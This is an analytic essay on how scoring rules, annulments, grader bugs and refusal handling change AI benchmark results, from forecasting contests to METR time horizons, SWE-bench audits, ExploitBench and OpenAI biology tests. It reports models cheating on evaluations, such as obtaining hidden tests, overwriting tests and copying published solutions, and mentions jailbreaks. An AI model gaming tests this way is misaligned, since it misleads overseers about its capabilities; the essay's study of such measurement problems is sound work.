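A well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% on 100 questions, of which 90 resolve Yes, has an average Brier score of 0.09. Suppose the platform then annuls eight of the questions, which is roughly the historical rate on Metaculus according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). If the eight are a representative sample, the expected average stays at 0.09. If instead four come from the ten questions that resolved No and four from the 90 that resolved Yes, the average falls to 0.062. The forecaster also appears too cautious, because 93% of the remaining questions resolved Yes.

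We have some reason to expect such a tilt, because questions are usually annulled over something their writers hadn't foreseen. Bosse and colleagues describe a case in which a US government shutdown stopped the collection of data that a question depended on. Annulling the question was fair, but a forecaster who had anticipated the shutdown got no credit.

The possibility of annulment also changes the best forecast, because forecasters are scored only on questions that aren't annulled. They should therefore report the chance of a Yes given that the question isn't annulled. If an event is 30% likely, but half the time it would happen in a form too ambiguous to rule on and the question would be annulled, the best forecast is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. This could matter for questions about dangerous capabilities, where a first demonstration is likely to be partial or contested, while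 the absence of one is easy to confirm.

### The gap between AI and human forecasters

AI and human forecasters now score so closely that a single ruling on a disputed question could change who is ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question. The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points over 99 questions in the spring and 20.03 points over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025.

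These head-to-head scores are 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. If the bots forecast 70% and the professionals 60%, the bots gain 15 points when the question resolves Yes and lose 29 when it resolves No, so changing the resolution moves the score on that question by 44 points. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 0.45 points, which is more than the summer gap.

Some disagreements are bigger. On one question, about how Metaculus's own bots would place in its Quarterly Cup, Metaculus shows the bots at 81% and the professionals at 0.7%. The question resolved Yes, so the bots gained about 475 points under the head-to-head formula. They would have lost 165 if it had resolved No. A wrong ruling on a question like this would move a 99-question average by about 6.5 points, more than five times the spring gap.

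None of this makes the 2025 result doubtful, because erasing the professionals' 20-point lead over 93 questions would take 42 reversals of the 70-against-60 kind, all on questions where the original resolution favoured the professionals. Metaculus had also already removed the obvious problem questions, annulling four of the 100 set for the professionals and dropping three more because the human and bot versions didn't match.

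The summer gap is different because a reversed ruling could change which team finished ahead. The sensible conclusion would still be that the two were about level. The gap's p-value was 0.935, so chance alone would produce one at least that large most of the time, and it was not evidence of a human lead. The choice of team mattered much more. All 274 bots combined scored 12.08 points below the professionals, so the claim that "AI is level with the best humans" holds for the ten best bots but not for the whole field.

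The gap in Brier scores between superforecasters and language models has narrowed similarly on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model in October 2025. By July 2026, FRI judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months for a reason unrelated to rulings on outcomes. Their underlying score hadn't changed, but the anchor used to rescale the index had risen.

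### When language models write and resolve the questions

Using more questions would make any single ruling matter less, but people are slow at writing and resolving them. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, used language models with web access for both tasks. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rated each draft for quality, lack of ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and only questions with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

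Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 cases in which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system made four errors on these questions. It reversed two outcomes, one in each direction, and answered two questions that it should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

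They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, and say this is better than Metaculus's 8%. That claim is probably too strong, because the interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate, and the two sets of questions cover different subjects and periods. When outside forecasters read 149 of the questions before the outcomes were known, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some of those presumably resolved without trouble because the situation that would have exposed the flaw never arose.

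On their own, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. They tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source, and they were weak at establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. Answering it meant searching a database, and an absence of news stories proved little. On a question about federal road-safety grants, Gemini relied on the "last updated" date on the current web page. Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right weeks.

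Errors at this rate seem very unlikely to account for Gemini 3 Pro's whole lead over GPT-5. Gemini had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. It was also the main resolver, and a model may make the same misreading when it forecasts and when it resolves. But two reversals per 100 questions means about 30 in the full set. To produce the whole gap, the two models' forecasts would have to differ by an average of 37 percentage points on those 30 questions, with every error favouring Gemini. Errors could more easily account for the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, though neither of those models helped resolve the questions.

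### When would AI match the virologists?

In 2025, FRI published a study in which success was hard to define. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each describing something language models had become able to do.

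In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but *AI and biological risk* reports that their median for this scenario rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, which is less than double, while the experts' rose fivefold.

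Most participants also predicted that AI would first match a top team of virologists after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, to measure how well teams of virologists do on it. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

The date when AI matched virologists depends on what counts as a match. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. If matching "virologists" means beating a typical one, the date is earlier still, since SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says models had begun to surpass experts about a year before. FRI set a higher bar, the best of five teams, but its wording varies slightly between AI that "matches" the top team and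 AI that outperforms it. If the scores are close, an AI could match the top team without outperforming it.

The human baseline was also unknown when people made their forecasts, so they had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well a team of virologists would score. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured the human teams after seeing how much weight the experts gave to this scenario. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 for measuring how a group performs. Using the best of five teams as the standard is also slightly arbitrary, because the top score would probably have been higher if SecureBio had tested 20.

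Still, ambiguity explains only a small part of the forecasting error, and most participants expected slower progress. Using the best team instead of the typical virologist as the standard shifts the date by roughly a year, while the median forecast was off by at least five years.

How to treat the 1.5% estimate is less clear. Taken literally, the experts' condition was met, so their estimate of the risk should now be five times the baseline. But they may have expected a model that could match the top team to be more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be. An expert who learned that the test was easier than expected could reasonably lower the conditional estimate instead. FRI described another threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats, as "likely" met, which would not be enough to resolve a forecasting question.

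The same study found that safeguards could offset much of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

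A later trial by Active Site measured whether language models helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had forecasters commit in advance to how their risk estimates would change with each possible result. According to FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

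### General AI and OpenAI's risk levels

A question can also have precise criteria that measure something other than its headline. Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. The criteria require a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since lapsed, and to score 90% on a test of common-sense reading. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

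A model could do research-level mathematics and still fail because it hadn't been trained on a video game from 1984. The SAT condition also limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the public internet has probably read more than that. A strict resolver would have to reject that model however well it did on the exam, and a lenient one would have to explain why the limit no longer mattered. Someone who quotes the forecast as a date for general AI is relying on a combination of four tests that seemed sensible when the question's author chose them.

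Questions about a developer's own risk ratings have a further problem, because the developer can change the scale. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey asked people to predict the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI then had four levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025, it dropped the lower two, leaving High and Critical.

Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to Low, 60% to Medium and 30% to High. If no model reaches High, a resolver could combine Low and Medium into one category, which the forecaster gave 70%, for a log score of −0.36. The resolver could instead judge that the outcome would have been Medium under the old rules, for a score of −0.51, or annul the question, for no score at all. If a model does reach the new High, the score is −1.20, even if the new definition includes models that would have been Medium under the old one.

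The meaning of High was open to interpretation. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5 as a precaution. *AI and biological risk* quotes the company as saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The precautionary decision could justify a Yes resolution for a question about how OpenAI would classify the model, but not for one about whether the model had the capability.

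## How far does a score move when success is defined differently?

When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, under three rules for such attempts.

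| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR calls the first rule its standard methodology but doesn't argue for it. The obvious reason for the rule is that copying the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. But the rule also counts as failures any tasks the model cheated on but could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the attempts as successes can make the estimate too high, because it credits the model with tasks it could not have solved honestly.

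Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that they would otherwise have gone about as well as the honest ones. If Sol mostly cheated when it was stuck, discarding removes attempts that would probably have failed, which raises the estimate. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Testers have the same three options when a model refuses a task, a problem that comes up mostly in biology.

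The lenient rule has some merit in a test of dangerous capabilities, because finding holes in a test environment is similar to finding holes in a company's network. But that is a reason to measure the skill separately, since a program that only looks finished is of no use to a lab that wants to automate its research.

METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so part of the gap between 11 and 270 hours may be due to how clearly the instructions ruled out the shortcuts.

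The same problem arose earlier with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published results in April 2026. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the model's horizon was 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Smith's article is AI-generated and second-hand, so these figures are less reliable than those for Sol. If they are right, the scoring rule also determined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of roughly 12 hours.

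### Why a time horizon moves so much

A time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, in human working time. It isn't how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six independent runs at each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

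*p*(*t*) = logistic(*a* − *b* · log₂ *t*), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*a* reflects how well the model does on one-hour tasks, and *b* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks double in length. Its chance of success is 50% when *a* − *b* · log₂ *t* is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours.

Suppose *b* is 0.6. If *a* is 1.8, the horizon is 2³, or 8 hours. If a more generous definition of success raises *a* to 3.0, the horizon becomes 2⁵, or 32 hours. The model's success rate on 8-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 77%, so a reader who sees the horizon quadruple may overestimate how much the grades changed.

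The effect is larger when the curve is flatter. If *b* is 0.3, the same rise in success on 8-hour tasks, from 50% to 77%, moves the horizon from 8 to 128 hours. In general, adding an amount *d* to *a* multiplies the horizon by 2^(*d*/*b*).

The definition of success can also change the slope if cheating is concentrated in the long tasks. The first curve, with its 8-hour horizon, gives 86% success on one-hour tasks and 23% on 32-hour tasks. If counting cheats as successes left the first figure unchanged and raised the second to 60%, a curve through those two points would have a slope of about 0.28 and cross 50% at nearly 90 hours, although no task in the example takes longer than 32 hours. Something like this probably happened with Sol, since cheating attempts made up most or all of the data on several long tasks.

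METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to passing most of it. When few tasks are hard enough to tell strong models apart, a ruling on any one of them has a large effect on the score. The critique *How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about METR's original task set, which had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell.

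Scores also depend on how much cheating is detected, because a cheating run that nobody notices is counted as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and score. METR says it has improved its automated monitors, which should make newer estimates more trustworthy, but a better monitor can also lower a model's score when the model hasn't changed. Better monitoring could also explain some of the difference in detected cheating between Sol and older models.

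### What the checklist found in ten benchmarks

METR at least published its rule. In many benchmarks, the working definition of success is in the grading code, and users learn it only when somebody reads that code.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for this purpose and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in task validity (what it takes to pass), and seven had flaws in outcome validity (how the result is recorded). The researchers then ran experiments to measure the errors, including some in an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which they helped repair.

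| Benchmark | Flaw | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every deliberately impossible request | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A command in a log counts as a successful attack even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
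| WebArena | The grader ignores surplus text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the authors wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests in τ-bench because the only criterion was that the database stay unchanged. Under that criterion, an agent that wrongly changes a ticket fails, but an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that reads the rules and declines.

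CVE-Bench is the closest of these to a dangerous capability evaluation, because it asks agents to attack web applications with real vulnerabilities. Besides the log check in the table, Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug in the check for one type of attack, because agents passed it so consistently. They found that it counted the attack as successful whenever something contacted a forbidden server, so agents could pass by contacting the server directly without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by another 10%.

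Most of these errors raise the model's score. That is embarrassing in ordinary benchmarking, but in a safety test it mostly means that a developer adds safeguards earlier than necessary. OSWorld's error is more worrying because it lowered the score. Thirteen of its 46 browser tasks had broken, which reduced a leading agent's score by 28 points. If a test of dangerous abilities broke in the same way, a model could score below an indicative threshold because a web page's layout had changed.

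The errors that inflate scores also weaken OpenAI's case for treating its scores as lower bounds, which holds only if the grader isn't giving credit for things the model didn't do.

### Following the route to a pass

A correct answer can still be weak evidence of a capability if the model found the answer rather than working it out. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to look for evidence that the test contained a shortcut, that the shortcut affected the run, and that the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it did not count as taking a shortcut.

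The researchers found misleading scores in 431 of the records, or 18%. Frontier Science, a set of research problems, accounts for 331 of these. In the rest of the audit the rate was about 5%, and some benchmarks had no cases. These percentages do not show how common the problem is in general, because for five benchmarks the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious.

The judge seems to have undercounted copying. In 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science records, it identified 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged two in which the agent had done the work.

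The Frontier Science result depends on what counts as solving a problem. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 passed 494 of their 960 combined attempts. Of those passes, 331 were misleading, and in most of these the agent had found the paper behind the problem and transcribed its solution. Counting all 331 as failures would lower the pass rate from 51% to 17%. The agents had often broken no rules, however, and Shao and colleagues point out that an ordinary web search can comply with every rule of a test and still ruin the measurement.

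For a benchmark meant to measure scientific reasoning, 17% is the more accurate score, although some agents that copied might have succeeded without copying. A safety evaluator could reasonably prefer 51%, because somebody who wants a dangerous procedure doesn't care whether the model derived it or found it in a paper, as long as it works. But that person might also have found the paper alone, in which case the model added little. Before choosing the rule, an evaluator has to know whether the threshold concerns the model's reasoning, its ability to supply a working procedure, or how much it adds to what a person could find alone.

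Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut in only five cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00. The largest gap came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, the grader timed a program on the same inputs it had used for a warm-up, so an agent could store the answers during the warm-up and reuse them in the timed run. Storing results this way is common in programming, and it was a problem here only because the score was supposed to reflect the speed of the calculation.

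Stricter rules can shrink a score much further. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. They kept a pass only if the benchmark's own grader reproduced it, the agent had visibly computed the answer, the agent made no serious false claim alongside it, and five repeat runs all landed in the same score band. They kept 19 of the 84 passes (23%), and 42% of 180 passes on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

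The 23% figure may understate the agents' true success rate, because it counts against them both inconsistency and passes that the researchers couldn't re-grade offline. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of five fails the stability check, but that rate is enough for many kinds of harm. Sediqin and colleagues also found grading errors in both directions, so some recorded failures should have been graded higher.

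### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified

The repair problems in SWE-bench come from open-source software, and the tests come from the original human fixes. The model sees neither the tests nor the fix. In 2024, OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached Medium risk for autonomy, a category in an earlier version of its framework.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that the original benchmark made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. The developers flagged 38% for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject valid repairs. One test required a warning message to match the exact wording that the human programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read.

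OpenAI removed a problem if any of its three reviewers found a serious flaw, which eliminated 68% of the problems, and admitted that this was probably overzealous. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 500 problems it kept, up from 16% on the original set. Some of that increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the original set contained impossible ones.

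Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave up on the cleaned version as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name.
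- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

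GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the full benchmark. In one of these, its reasoning showed that it knew from release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. Overly strict tests lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and it was impossible to tell from the total how far the two effects cancelled out.

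The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it could hardly have found many errors of a third kind, in which a wrong repair passes. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct repair.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the other tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten of the 80 points must come from broken tasks.

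This is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. The engineers identified overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an incomplete fix can pass those tests. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI says results of this kind inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so flaws in them could affect its safety decisions.

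### Code that passes and code that people would accept

Even a sound test covers only part of what programmers want from a fix. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an early indication of how much it leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% (±19 points) of a small set of software issues, but METR staff read a sample of its work and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the project without changes.

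METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison with maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and could accept each repair or ask for changes. The repairs came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

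The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the maintainers' scores and the higher automatic ones by 11 points, from 35 to 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

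Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Some worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after review. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style.

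These complaints matter more for some thresholds than for others. At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, a model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable research engineer as an assistant, and an engineer whose code needs rewriting half the time doesn't fit that description. But an attacker has no reason to mind verbose code that works, so for a cybersecurity threshold, passing the tests may be closer to the right definition of success than the maintainers' approval.

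METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often the automatic tests reject good work can both be right, although they seem to conflict. METR's maintainers looked at 31 rejected repairs, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had been unfair. OpenAI found flaws in most of the problems it audited, but it chose problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. A flawed test can also reject a repair that was wrong anyway. Together, the findings suggest that unfair rejections become a larger share of the failures as models improve and solve the fair problems.

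### Partial credit in ExploitBench

Cybersecurity evaluators must also decide how much of an attack counts as success, because an attack usually takes several steps and a model may complete only some of them. Many older benchmarks required a proof of concept, a demonstration that a bug exists. Anthropic points out that this shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

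*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process of exploiting a bug into 16 steps, called flags. It uses 41 bugs, all already fixed, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program checks every flag, and Epoch AI reports the average fraction that a model captures. The flags fall into five tiers, which *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) lists as follows: two flags for reaching the faulty code; three for triggering the bug; four for gaining some control inside the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack; five for getting beyond the sandbox; and two for taking over the program and running the attacker's own code.

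A model could capture every flag in the first three tiers on every bug and score 9 out of 16, or 56%, without ever escaping the sandbox. The final tier, which would worry a browser's users most, is worth only 12.5% of the marks.

Results from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* show how much the choice matters.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
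|---|---|---|
| Average flags out of 16 | 9.90 (62%) | 5.51 (34%) |
| Bugs on which it reached the top tier, out of 41 | 21 (51%) | 2 (5%) |

Mythos Preview scores a little under twice as much as GPT-5.5 with partial credit, and more than ten times as much under an all-or-nothing rule. Both models would meet an indicative threshold of 30% with partial credit, but only Mythos Preview would meet it under the all-or-nothing rule. Every other model in the comparison would score zero under that rule because none reached the top tier.

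Both rows include runs in which a person occasionally gave the model a hint. Without hints, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30. Whether a success with a hint should count depends on whether the threshold concerns a model acting alone or one helping a person with some knowledge of the subject.

Partial credit gives better early warning, because a developer that counted only complete exploits would see zeros and then, perhaps, a sudden jump. But the strict count is closer to what most thresholds describe, because a model that gets two-thirds of the way to taking over a browser still doesn't control it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* uses a measure between the two, the share of runs that reach either of the top two tiers, since several public models had stalled just below them.

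The number of attempts also changes the score. One chart in *ExploitBench* combines three attempts at each bug and counts any flag the model captured in at least one. If a model has a 30% chance of capturing a flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance over three. The combined total can therefore exceed the model's total from any single attempt. Combining attempts is a reasonable way to estimate what a patient attacker could get from a model, but the result isn't comparable with a score from one attempt.

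### The case for strict automatic scoring

Human graders can be inconsistent too, which is a good reason not to replace faulty grading programs with them too quickly. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted, even though they rated most of those repairs at least 80% of the way to being ready. A program gives the same verdict on the same work every time, and it can score the thousand or so runs in a METR evaluation without fatigue. Using a program also fixes the definition of success before anybody knows which model will benefit.

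A grading program's mistakes are also easier to fix. Once Zhu and colleagues had found the faulty log check in CVE-Bench, they could correct it for every agent at once. Slight differences in taste between four maintainers can't be corrected that way. A careful author can also make a program hard to cheat. ExploitBench's grader runs each exploit several times, with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so an attack that relies on memorised addresses fails.

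A grader's errors matter less when they affect every model alike, which its defenders expect when the same program scores them all. OSWorld's broken web pages are one such error, because any agent would run into them. But with cheating, the size of the error depends on the model. If the figures for GPT-5.4 are right, it gained seven hours from a lenient rule and passed Claude Opus 4.6 as a result.

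## What counts as a dangerous result in a biology evaluation?

When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a 60-question biology test, the result depended on how it scored the model's refusals. The multiple-choice questions cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from experience and rarely write down. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score of 63.33%, which is below the indicative threshold of 80%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct answers.

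If OpenAI scored each question once, the model got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused 16. Evaluators can treat the refusals in three ways. With *c* correct answers and *r* refusals out of *n* questions:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives *c*/*n* = 38/60, or 63%.
- Leaving refusals out gives *c*/(*n* − *r*) = 38/44, or about 86%.
- Counting refusals as correct gives (*c* + *r*)/*n* = 54/60, or 90%. OpenAI calls this the refusal-adjusted score.

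Refusals can be counted as wrong, which assumes that the model knew none of the answers to those questions, or as correct, which assumes that it knew them all. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others. Discarding the attempts in which models cheated on METR's evaluations makes a similar assumption.

Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. By guessing randomly among the four options, it would have gotten about 4 right, for a total score of 70%. If it had done as well as on the questions it answered, it would have gotten about 14 right. It was therefore probably capable of passing, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

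OpenAI also counts "safe completions", replies that deliberately stop short of a full answer, as refusals. Someone has to decide how incomplete a reply must be to count as a refusal, and on this test that decision can add a full point for a question the model only partly answered.

How refusals are treated doesn't change the verdict on OpenAI's three other tests for the High threshold in biology. The table gives the published scores, except for the middle column, which is calculated from the other two.

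| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, on faults in published procedures | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on faults in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra is far above the threshold in virology and well below it on ProtocolQA, however refusals are counted. Overall, it passes three of the four tests if refusals count as correct and two if they count as wrong. OpenAI cited the three passes when it decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because the scores may be too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Retiring them would leave the pass in virology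 and the fail on ProtocolQA.

Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution, since a user might bypass the model's safety training and get the answers. But it makes scores hard to compare between models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training.

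SecureBio's results in the same system card leave out refusals. Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's evaluation on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is also the source of OpenAI's virology questions. SecureBio's figure is called "refusal-corrected" and OpenAI's 63.1% is called "refusal-adjusted", so a reader could easily take them for the same measure. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's result as well lowers it to 60.2%, which closes about half the gap. The rest could come from differences between the model versions that SecureBio and OpenAI tested.

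Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, would avoid most of this problem. OpenAI does this for its Critical threshold in biology, although the helpful-only version isn't always more capable. On a test about protein function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher score.

### Where the thresholds come from

Three of the four High thresholds are estimates of the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than the scores of about four in five experts. For the virology test, the 78th percentile among SecureBio's 36 virologists was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. ProtocolQA's threshold comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and TroubleshootingBench's from 12. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so recruiting one or two different people could move it noticeably.

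For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and found that these answers were right 80% of the time. This can be a much higher standard than a typical expert's score. Suppose 15 experts each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another. A majority of them will choose the right answer on about 79% of the questions. If OpenAI had instead set the threshold at the average expert's 60%, Astra would have exceeded it even with its refusals counted as wrong. The treatment of refusals affects the verdict for any threshold between 64% and 90%.

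A different threshold could also change the result on ProtocolQA. The current threshold of 54% represents an unusually good scientist, so one based on a typical scientist would be lower. At 42%, for example, Astra would pass unless refusals counted as wrong.

OpenAI's new tests of the Critical threshold involve predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and it had no comparable human scores for them. To set thresholds for three of the four tests, it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It writes of each of the three: "Setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult." It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

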